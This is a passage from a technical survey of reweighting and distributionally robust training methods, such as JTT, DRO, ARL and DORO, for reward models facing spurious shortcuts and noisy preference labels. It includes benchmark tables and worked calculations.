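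Another 2026 method, POTER, scores higher on the faces but does not use errors. It weights each training example by how closely the example resembles a small set of examples with group labels (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*). All the methods in this table used group labels for tuning, and POTER also used them to compute its weights.

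| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (2021) | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR (2023) | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| MARLA (2026) | 90.7% | 85.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| POTER (2026) | 90.9% | 90.4% | not reported | 71.0% |

Methods that use errors have improved slowly. JTT averaged 77.4% over the four datasets, AFR 78.6% and MARLA 79.6%. On the sentence pairs, the dataset closest to preference data, MARLA did no better than the 69.5% that Gourabathina and colleagues got from ordinary training. MARLA's main advantage is that it loses little accuracy when tuned without group labels. Methods of this kind are also vulnerable to mislabelled data. In tests by Jo and colleagues, AFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 52.9% when 30% of the training labels were wrong.

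The results on the faces point to a limit that better weighting formulas can't remove. The second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst one, and AFR gave the larger group far too much of the total weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find weights that would balance the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed too. Retraining the last layer with weights based on the true groups reached 86%. The same limit applies to comparisons, because these methods give two comparisons the same weight if the reference model gives them the same margin, even if only one belongs to a neglected group.

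Some indirect evidence suggests that a developer could calculate weights for comparisons with little compute. The weights that Wang and colleagues calculated with a 9-billion-parameter reward model also reduced style bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. They chose those weights using benchmark losses, though, and weights based on errors may not transfer as well.

### Several shortcuts at once

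Upweighting errors can also replace one shortcut with another. Suppose the response with richer formatting was chosen in 85% of the 1,000 comparisons, independently of length and quality, and the reference model has learned length and formatting but not quality. As in the earlier example with two shortcuts, its errors are the 100 comparisons in which the shorter response won.

With λ = 9, length becomes useless to the second model, but formatting still agrees with the choice 85% of the time and quality only 80%, so the second model follows formatting. Of the 150 comparisons in which the plainer response won, the reference model ranked 135 correctly, because the longer response also won in those, while the second model ranks none correctly. Someone who checked only the length groups would see accuracy rise from 0% to 85% where the shorter response won and conclude that JTT had worked.

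Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after work from 2023 that found it in practice. Combinations of shortcuts are also harder to remove. *MiMu* (2025) reports that its method worked less well on test data with several shortcuts than on data with one, possibly because the model had learned how the shortcuts interact.

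Upweighting can also be less effective when few training examples contradict a shortcut, because repeating those examples adds no new information. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) applied JTT to another set of sentence pairs and found that it helped least with a shortcut based on antonyms, perhaps because few training examples contradicted it.

A developer could try to remove several shortcuts by repeating the procedure and keeping the earlier weights. In the example, the second model's errors are the 150 comparisons in which the plainer response won. Multiplying their weights by 5.7 means that formatting no longer predicts the choice either, and a third model then follows quality. But the third model errs on the 200 comparisons in which the lower-quality response won, and multiplying their weights by four would stop quality from predicting the choice as well. Each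 round removes whichever feature the last model relied on, and nothing in the pooled data shows when to stop.

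## How do methods that reweight adversarially work?

With repeated upweighting, the developer has to guess when to stop. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead builds a limit into the training objective. The developer chooses how far the reweighted data may differ from the pool, and training guards against the worst case within that distance. The weights depend on the current model's losses, so they change as it learns.

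Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used DRO to protect groups that the data doesn't label. They were concerned about systems such as speech recognisers, which can be accurate on average but fail on a minority accent. People with that accent stop using the system, so the next training set contains fewer of them and the next model is worse for them. In a simulation of this cycle, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences led ordinary training to favour one group, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the other. With DRO, accuracy for the smaller group held at about 80%.

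The method works without group labels, given only α, a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the data.

### The mean loss of the worst fraction

The simplest version minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. With α = 0.1, this is the mean loss over the worst tenth. Minimising CVaR is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in which the adversary can raise an example's weight to at most 1/α times its normal level.

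CVaR can also be written without sorting the examples:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[(loss − η)₊] },

where E is the average over the pool and (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Comparisons with a loss below η have no effect on training, and those above it all count equally.

CVaR is at least as large as the mean loss L(g) of every group whose share p is α or more. For any η,

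L(g) ≤ η + E[(loss − η)₊ within g] ≤ η + (1/p) × E[(loss − η)₊]

≤ η + (1/α) × E[(loss − η)₊].

The second step holds because the group's contribution to the pooled average is at most the average itself. Since the inequality holds for every η, it holds for the η that gives CVaR. A model with a low CVaR therefore has a low loss on every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody has thought of.

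In the 1,000 comparisons from the first section, the length-only model has a loss of 0.11 when the longer response won and 2.30 when the shorter one did. With α = 0.1, CVaR is 2.30, which equals the loss on the neglected group, the comparisons that the shorter response won.

### Weights for other distances

Hashimoto and colleagues used the χ² distance, which is the average of (w − 1)², where w is an example's weight relative to normal. The worst-case loss is then

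min over η of { η + c × √E[(loss − η)₊²] }, with c = √(1 + (1/α − 1)²).

Comparisons with loss below η again have no effect, but each one above it is weighted in proportion to loss − η, so those with the highest loss count most. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about making DRO less sensitive to outliers, proves that this quantity is never smaller than CVaR, so it also bounds the loss of every group.

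This constant comes from a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for α = 0.1. A group that makes up a tenth of the data is only at distance 9 from the pool, so the radius also allows many distributions that no group of that size could produce.

Total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, or simply the total weight that has moved. A short argument gives the worst-case weights. Moving a little weight from example i to example j changes the average loss in proportion to loss_j − loss_i. The best destination is always the single hardest example, because nothing caps its weight. The best source is the easiest example until its weight reaches zero, then the next easiest. The adversary therefore moves weight ρ from the easiest examples to the single hardest one, and the worst-case loss is

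ρ × (highest loss) + (1 − ρ) × (mean loss of the hardest fraction 1 − ρ).

In a batch of ten, each comparison starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the hardest comparison's weight rises to 0.3 and the weights of the two easiest fall to zero. With ρ = 1, the hardest comparison has all the weight.

The table compares the three rules on an invented batch. The CVaR and χ² sets are just large enough to include any group with a fifth of the data.

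| Margin | Loss | CVaR, α = 0.2 | χ², radius 4 | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.31 to 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 each |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 and 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case loss | | 2.18 | 2.39 | 1.23 |

Total variation looks mild here only because the batch is small. If it were applied to a million comparisons at once, ρ = 0.2 would give one comparison a fifth of the total weight, so the method's behavior depends on the batch size. Covering small groups also requires a large ρ. A group with a tenth of the data is at a distance of 0.9 from the pool, and at ρ = 0.9 the hardest comparison in a batch of ten gets all the weight, even though it could easily be a rating mistake.

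### The worst examples may not form a group

The bound on group losses can be very loose, because the worst examples may have nothing in common except a high loss. In the 1,000 comparisons, a model that uses only quality has an average loss of 0.50 both when the longer response won and when the shorter one did. But in 200 comparisons the lower-quality response won, and the model's loss on each of these is 1.61. CVaR with α = 0.1 averages the loss over only the worst 100 comparisons, so it is 1.61, about three times the loss of either group.

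A model that gives every pair a margin of zero has a CVaR of 0.69. No combination of length and quality does better at α = 0.1, because the adversary can raise weights tenfold, enough to make each signal wrong half the time. So if a developer sets α to the true size of the neglected group, as the theory recommends, training produces this zero-margin model, which can't rank responses. This calculation is for the invented example and doesn't come from these papers. The guarantee still holds, since no group has a loss above 0.69, but the quality-only model would have been better for both groups.

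Hashimoto and colleagues recognised this problem. They expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group has the same loss, and loosest when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses. They consider the method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, partly because the groups it implies may differ from those known to have suffered discrimination.

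They reply that a loose bound can still help in practice. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard-American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 paid online workers who used the systems to retype tweets. They then simulated how user numbers would change over time. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight fall for the majority.

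This is encouraging but indirect evidence. The researchers assigned the dialects to the workers, who may not have spoken them, and the workers used the system only briefly. Their comments suggest that satisfaction rose because they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference that the training loss did not measure.

### When DRO gives the same ranking as ordinary training

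A reward model can reduce its worst-case loss without changing which responses it prefers. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that DRO tends to do this in classification.

The reason is easiest to see with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The adversary can then only move weight from right answers to wrong ones. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that in this case

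CVaR_α = min(1, error rate / α).

The length-only model is wrong 10% of the time and the quality-only model 20%, so with α = 0.5 their CVaRs are 20% and 40%. The model with the lower average error always has the lower CVaR, unless α is so small that both CVaRs are 100%. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad family of distances that includes χ².

Training uses a smooth loss, so the adversary's weights can also depend on the size of each error. Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't help when data is unlimited and the model can represent any function, because DRO with the logistic loss then has a solution that makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training data. The Bradley–Terry loss is the logistic loss applied to a margin, so the result carries over to rankings. For limited models, Hu and colleagues prove only that any solution DRO settles on is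 also one that ordinary training could settle on with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

Their result for the ideal case assumes a differentiable distance function, which excludes total variation, but CVaR behaves similarly in the 1,000 comparisons. For every α above 0.2, the model with the lowest CVaR follows length whenever length and quality conflict, as ordinary training does. With α = 0.3, it drops quality, the less accurate signal in the pool, and uses length alone. The adversary can then raise weights by a factor of 3.3, which is enough to make quality wrong half the time but leaves length right at least two-thirds of the time.

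The size of the margins also matters, because reinforcement learning uses the scores and not just the ranking. DRO does little good here either. It reduces the margin in favour of the longer response only from 0.81 to 0.69 when length and quality conflict, but from 3.58 to 0.69 when they agree, so it has mostly removed the contribution of quality.

Real networks have limited data, and DRO can change their decisions. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, added the meaningless opening "so ," to 95% of the negative film reviews in a dataset and 5% of the positive ones. Worst-group accuracy was 2.2% with ordinary training and 28.1% with a group-free form of DRO. The theorem doesn't rule this out. The words of a review nearly always show whether it is positive, so the most accurate classifier would ignore the opening, and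 extra weight on reviews that break the pattern can help a network learn to ignore it. Preference data are less favourable because people's choices are hard to predict from the text, so even an ideal model could gain accuracy by using length.

Zhai and colleagues instead choose at random between several models. If a coin toss decides whether the length-only or the quality-only model ranks each pair, the CVaR of the error rate at α = 0.1 is 60%, compared with 100% for either model alone. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter response won is 40%, compared with 0% for the length-only model. Their algorithm builds the set of models by repeatedly increasing the weight of examples that earlier models got wrong. It lowered CVaR for small α on four datasets, but training took three to six times as long with 30 models. They caution that the lowest CVaR need not give the lowest worst-group loss, and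 that people can exploit a random decision by asking again. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores many thousands of times, so it would respond to the average of the models.

### Limiting what the adversary can pick out

Both objections depend on the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. Hu and colleagues remove that freedom by letting the adversary reweight only groups that the developer has named. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the classes as groups and measuring the error under the worst reweighting of those groups. Unrestricted DRO did better than ordinary training on two datasets, tied on one and did worse on five. The restricted version did better on seven, in one case cutting the error from 30.4% to 19.1%, but it needs group labels.

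*Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (ARL) restricts the adversary without labels. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second network, f, to set each example's weight from its features x and label y. The objective is

min over the learner, max over the adversary: Σ λ(x_i, y_i) × loss_i,

where λ(x_i, y_i) = 1 + n × f(x_i, y_i) / Σ f(x_j, y_j)

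and n is the number of examples. The output of f is between 0 and 1. No weight falls below 1, so every example still counts, and the weights always average 2, so the adversary can't raise the loss just by increasing all of them. The two networks take turns to update.

CVaR protects any large enough set of examples, whereas ARL protects a set only if the adversary can pick it out with a function of x and y. A neglected group that can't be identified from the features therefore gets no protection. Randomly scattered labelling mistakes are hard for a simple adversary to pick out, so they should get less weight, although Lahoti and colleagues still found that ARL got worse as they added wrong labels. A more flexible adversary can pick out smaller groups but is more likely to fit individual outliers. A linear adversary worked best in their experiments.

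Lahoti and colleagues predicted income from census records, law students' outcomes from admissions data, and whether defendants would reoffend. They removed race and sex from the training data and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They tuned ARL and ordinary training for overall AUC, without group labels.

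| AUC in the worst group | Income | Law school | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| χ² DRO, tuned as its designers proposed | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| χ² DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

ARL gained 1.4 points on income and 0.8 on law school, and lost 1.6 on reoffending. These changes are small, whereas DRO without the restriction lost at least five points on two of the three datasets. On income and law school, ARL also did slightly better than weighting each example by the inverse of its true group's share.

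The reoffending data may have been harder because its features revealed less about race. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on that data, compared with 90% on the income data and 94% on the law school data, although these figures mean little unless we know what share of each dataset belongs to the largest group. The labels in the reoffending data are also known to be noisy.

Some of the gain in predicting income probably came from balancing the classes, as with JTT. Only 23% of the people in that dataset had high incomes, and the adversary gave them high weights even when the learner classified them correctly. This benefit isn't available with preference comparisons.

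### Adversaries that read text

Michel and colleagues used a language model as the adversary, which is closer to what a reward model would need. Their method, P-DRO, first trains a language model on the training texts and their labels, then keeps one copy fixed and updates the other to make high-loss examples more probable. An example's weight is its probability under the updated copy divided by its probability under the fixed copy. The probabilities of similar texts tend to rise together, so the adversary upweights kinds of text instead of isolated examples.

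They tested it on the film reviews and on two tweet datasets labelled for toxicity. Each group in the tweet datasets was a combination of toxicity label and variety of English.

| Worst-group accuracy | Film reviews | 25,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| DRO with a KL limit and no groups | 28.1% | 54.1% | 17.5% |
| P-DRO | 35.0% | 69.1% | 30.3% |
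| Group DRO, with group labels | 67.7% | 74.5% | 55.2% |

P-DRO was the best method without group labels in all three tests. It closed about three-quarters of the gap to Group DRO on the smaller tweet collection, but only about 30% on the larger one. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points on the larger collection.

Training two networks against each other was unstable. On a simple two-dimensional problem, the most direct version failed every time, and the researchers had to replace the adversary's objective with an approximation. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) has the adversary output the weight directly, so it no longer has to model the text.

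The most recent method of this kind, from *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), combines reweighting with invariance. It rescales the adversary's weights separately within each environment, so the adversary can emphasise hard examples but can't shift weight from one environment to another. A KL penalty keeps the weight from concentrating on a few examples. On the hardest of three synthetic tests, worst-group accuracy was 68.4% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. The method needs environment labels or recorded variables from which to infer them.

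### What would an adversary for comparisons receive?

In ARL, the adversary receives the features and the label. For a comparison, these are the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice. The choice of inputs would largely determine which comparisons the adversary gives more weight.

An adversary that received only the prompt could raise the weight of neglected topics or languages. It would not give extra weight to mistakes spread evenly over the prompts. But it couldn't separate comparisons won by the shorter response from those won by the longer one, unless they came from different kinds of prompt.

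For a linear adversary, the developer would have to supply differences between the chosen and rejected responses, such as the difference in length. Adding the two responses and the label as separate inputs is not quite enough. If the responses appear in random order, whether the person chose the shorter one depends on length and label in combination, which a sum of separate terms can't express.

Suppose the adversary receives only that difference for the 1,000 comparisons. ARL's formula lets it give half of the total weight to the 100 comparisons won by the shorter response. Group DRO reached the same balance using labels, and at that balance the learner ranks by quality. If the adversary also receives the difference in quality, it can weight the comparisons so that each signal is wrong half the time, and the learner's best response is a margin of zero everywhere.

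An adversary that reads both responses in full may be too powerful, because it could learn to detect quality as well as length. It is safer to give the adversary only features that the developer suspects are shortcuts, but choosing them requires the kind of outside knowledge that the method was meant to replace.

No one appears to have published an ARL-style adversary for a reward model, though the literature is so large that one could have gone unnoticed. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training comparisons of Bradley–Terry reward models, but does so to specialise the models for chosen target datasets. *AdaJudge* (2026) emphasises hard comparisons with a fixed formula, multiplying the Bradley–Terry loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the person's choice. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 81 times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9.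 Like AFR's weights, the multiplier depends only on p, so it can't distinguish rating mistakes from neglected cases.

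## Are the hardest comparisons neglected cases or wrong labels?

Giving a hard comparison extra weight helps if it is a neglected case but does harm if its label is wrong. Weights based only on the loss treat the two alike, so their effect depends on how many wrong labels the data contain.

### How often people disagree

Asking the same person twice gives the most direct estimate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time, but only 58.6% (17 of 29) when their first preference had been slight.

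If each answer independently differs from a person's settled preference with probability ε, two answers match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 68% then corresponds to ε = 0.2, and 58.6% to about 0.29. These figures are rough because the sample is small, the responses differed in how they used remembered facts about the user, and some people may have switched to "about the same", which hardly counts as a mistake.

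Annotators also disagree with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and annotators often disagreed about which answer was better. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students as annotators and still had to remove 15% of the samples because the students could not reach a consensus.

A developer usually can't measure disagreement in an existing dataset. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few datasets have separate labels from several annotators. It compares crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In the PRISM dataset, only one person rated each conversation. Another widely used dataset, HelpSteer2, contains only combined scores.

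This disagreement can come from ambiguous text, different interpretations or different values (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026), and much of it isn't error. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a recorded choice may reflect a stable preference, a weak one that depends on context, or no preference at all, and researchers have no tools yet for telling which. Complex or ambiguous prompts also produce more disagreement (*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, 2026). Researchers have mostly tested the methods below by flipping labels at random, which doesn't reproduce this uneven pattern.

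### What the error set would contain

The calculations in this part don't come from any of the papers. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comparisons belong to a neglected group, and that the reference model misranks 60% of them, or 300. Suppose also that raters chose the wrong response in 20% of the other 9,500, or 1,900. If the reference model ranks those 1,900 correctly, it disagrees with their labels, so they all count as errors. The error set then has 2,200 comparisons, and only 14% of them come from the neglected group.

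Upweighting the hardest examples can work even when few of them are neglected cases. JTT succeeded on Waterbirds when the share was only 19%. But most of the other images it upweighted had correct labels, and giving extra weight to a wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

To see when it pushes too far, take a large set of comparisons that the model can't tell apart, with the same kind of response better in each. Raters recorded the wrong choice in a share ε of them. The reference model follows the majority, so its errors are exactly the flipped labels, and the developer multiplies their weight by λ. The second model must use one margin Δ in favour of the better response, and it minimises

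−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − λε log σ(−Δ).

The slope is zero when (1 − ε) σ(−Δ) = λε σ(Δ), which gives

Δ = log[(1 − ε) / (λε)].

With ε = 0.2, ordinary training (λ = 1) gives a margin of 1.39. Doubling the weight of the flipped labels (λ = 2) halves the margin to 0.69, λ = 4 reduces it to zero, and any larger λ makes the model score the worse response higher.

| Wrong labels | Neglected group's share of the error set | λ above which the preference reverses |
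|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 49 |
| 5% | 39% | 19 |
| 10% | 24% | 9 |
| 20% | 14% | 4 |
| 30% | 10% | 2.3 |

The same formula gives the limit of 36 in the earlier JTT example, where ε = 20/740, or 2.7%. The λ of 6 that JTT used on its two text datasets would reverse preferences wherever more than one label in seven was wrong.

AFR's weights are also fixed before the second stage, so they carry the same risk. If the first network gives the better response a probability of 0.8, a flipped label gets exp(0.6γ) times the weight of a correct one, and the preference reverses once γ exceeds 2.3. This is below the 2.75 that cancelled length in the earlier example.

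Weights that depend on the current model, such as the (1 − p)^γ in the focal loss that *AdaJudge* uses, behave differently. As the margin approaches zero, flipped and correct labels get the same multiplier, so the margin still favours the majority label. But the margin shrinks, from 1.39 to 0.52 with ε = 0.2 and γ = 2. A language model trained on that reward with β = 0.5 would favour the better response at odds of 2.8 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. CVaR shrinks the margin further, to zero, for any α up to 0.4.

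### Discarding the highest losses

The opposite policy is to assume that the examples with the highest losses are mistakes and drop them. Zhai and colleagues proposed this in the DORO paper after finding that DRO did worse than ordinary training on records of whether defendants reoffended, and that its accuracy fluctuated during training. To find out why, they ran five rounds of training an ordinary model and removing the 200 examples with the highest loss, which removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples in total. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. This hurt ordinary training only slightly, but DRO became unstable again and much less accurate.

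During training, DORO excludes a chosen fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. The excluded examples change as the model learns, so none is permanently excluded.

| Worst-group accuracy | Reoffending | Celebrity faces | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
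| χ² DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| χ² DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved both kinds of DRO on all three datasets, though some of the gains are within the uncertainty of the estimates. The researchers chose the settings and the stopping point using worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

DORO discarded very little in those settings. On the faces, with α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO set aside 0.5% of each batch, and fell when the fraction grew too large. Preference data would need a much larger fraction. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, removing most of the wrong labels means discarding about 2,000 of the 2,200 errors. If the neglected cases have losses typical of the error set, this also discards about 270 of the 300.

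The theory runs into the same difficulty. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of two numbers. One is three times the DORO loss, and the other is

(3/α) × S × √(ε / (1 − ε)),

where α is the smallest group's share, ε is the share of bad data, and S² is a limit on the average squared loss. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the second number is 30S. But a group that makes up 5% of the data can't have an average loss above S/√0.05, or about 4.5S, whatever the training method. At that noise level the guarantee adds nothing.

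Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, discarded far more data than DORO does, and they worked with preference data. They split the data in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and measured each comparison's loss under the model that had not seen it. They averaged these losses over three random splits and ranked the comparisons by the result. They then dropped the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and trained a new model on the rest.

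Training on the easy comparisons first and leaving out the hard ones raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The ordering made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard comparisons.

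Gao and colleagues don't think the hard comparisons were mainly mislabelled. When they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, the results did not improve. But this only rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, flipping all of them would leave 70% wrong. In a more careful test, they used a separate reward model to decide which labels to flip, and Mistral's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

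Their best evidence is that the larger model benefited from training on more of the hard comparisons. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion on the easiest 81%. A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so at least some of the comparisons that hurt the small model must have been difficult rather than mislabelled. Wrong labels probably contributed too, because hard comparisons did more damage in UltraFeedback, where earlier work had found mislabelled examples, than in the smaller and cleaner dataset.

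Removing the harder half of the data also removed some useful comparisons. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easier half. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of mathematics examples, which were often among the hard ones, and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%. The three other models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower than with ordinary DPO.

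The selected data may also have strengthened the length shortcut. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-adjusted win rate. On Mistral, the adjustment raises ordinary DPO's win rate from 12.5% to 15.1%, but lowers the win rate of the model trained on the easier half from 28.9% to 27.1%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, which would be expected if the reference models relied on length. They did not measure worst-group accuracy, so the higher average win rate doesn't show that the discarded comparisons were unnecessary.

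In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a similar choice when assembling training data for reward models. Some of their data were adversarial safety comparisons, in which the prompt disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look harmful. Adding all of these comparisons damaged the reward model's general accuracy more than it helped safety. Adding only those that an earlier version already ranked correctly improved safety with almost no loss of general accuracy. This filtering suited their purpose, but it also removed every adversarial comparison that the earlier version had ranked incorrectly.

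### Changing the emphasis in the loss

Developers can also keep every comparison and change how much the misranked ones affect the loss. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model initially misranks, even though those pairs have the largest gradients. It multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, which reduces the influence of misranked pairs, whereas focal loss increases it.

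| | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, FocalPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 47.5% | 49.8% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 48.2% | 54.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 33.1% | 34.6% | 16.4% | 17.1% |

FocalPO beat DPO on every measure, mostly by one or two points. A version that emphasised misranked pairs, with the multiplier (1 − p), did worse than DPO.

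The two changes were very different in size, so this is less direct evidence against upweighting errors than it looks. The following figures, which come from differentiating the three losses, compare the gradient of a pair that the model misranks by 2.2 with that of a pair it ranks correctly by 2.2.

| Loss | Misranked pair | Correctly ranked pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 to 1 |
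| FocalPO, p^0.05 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 7 to 1 |
| Emphasis on misranked pairs, (1 − p) | 1.02 | 0.02 | 52 to 1 |

FocalPO still gives the misranked pair seven times the influence of the other pair. The experiment therefore supports putting slightly less emphasis on errors than DPO does, and shows that putting much more is harmful. It did not test the moderate increases that a cautious developer would try. In both training datasets, models chose the preferred responses (GPT-4 in one and a reward model in the other), so the labeling errors may differ from those human raters make.

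For explicit reward models, *Skywork-Reward* has the most useful comparison of losses. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the same 80,000 preference pairs, once with each of eight losses, and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| Bradley–Terry with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 |
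| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 |
| Focal with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 |
| Squared error around a fixed margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| Cross-entropy on separate scores | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 |

Focal loss gained 0.4 points on Chat Hard, which contains deliberately misleading comparisons, and lost 1.5 on ordinary chat. So emphasising hard comparisons helped little, but it did not do the damage we would expect if many labels were wrong. However, the data were unusual because the researchers had already filtered out the adversarial pairs that their earlier model misranked, and a reward model had labelled about 73% of the comparisons. Labels from a single reward model should be much more consistent than those from many people.

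Some successful models are trained with hard-example losses. *AdaJudge* uses focal loss with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 on about 40,500 human-labelled comparisons. It raised the RM-Bench average of an 8-billion-parameter model from 67.3% to 71.1%. But every model in the controlled comparison, including the baselines, used the same loss, and the ablations changed only how the network combines and refines its internal features. The paper therefore provides no evidence about whether emphasising hard comparisons helped.

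*AdaJudge* does show that giving extra weight to errors isn't enough to remove style shortcuts. All nine controlled models scored below 50% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. With the smallest of the three base models, AdaJudge raised accuracy on easy comparisons from 79.1% to 92.2% but lowered it on hard ones from 34.7% to 21.1%, so that model relied on style more than its baseline did. AdaJudge also weights each comparison by the strength of the recorded preference, which may offset some noise, since people repeat slight preferences less reliably.

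### Can a method tell a wrong label from a hard one?

Two methods from 2026 try to estimate how far to trust each label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the recorded choice is right with probability p, they set the probability of seeing that label to

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p).

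A comparison with w = 1 counts as usual, one with w = 0.5 has no influence, and one with w = 0 counts as if its label were reversed. The method, RW-DPO, begins with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating w and updating the model. A penalty on low values of w keeps every comparison at full weight unless the model clearly contradicts it. In the language-model experiments, a clear contradiction meant a margin below −0.85, on a scale where 1 is roughly the standard deviation of all the margins. By the paper's formula, a comparison with a margin of −2 would have a weight of 0.66 after the first update.

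Luo and colleagues also prove that even someone who knew the true margin Δ, and thought a flip as likely as not, would have at least a 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|) chance of misjudging whether a single label had been flipped. This bound is 20% at a margin of 1.39 and 10% at 2.2. Finding every flipped label among n comparisons requires margins of about log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons, and few real preferences are that clear.

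They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons after flipping some labels at random. The table gives each model's win rate against DPO trained without the added flips.

| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO, another method that corrects labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

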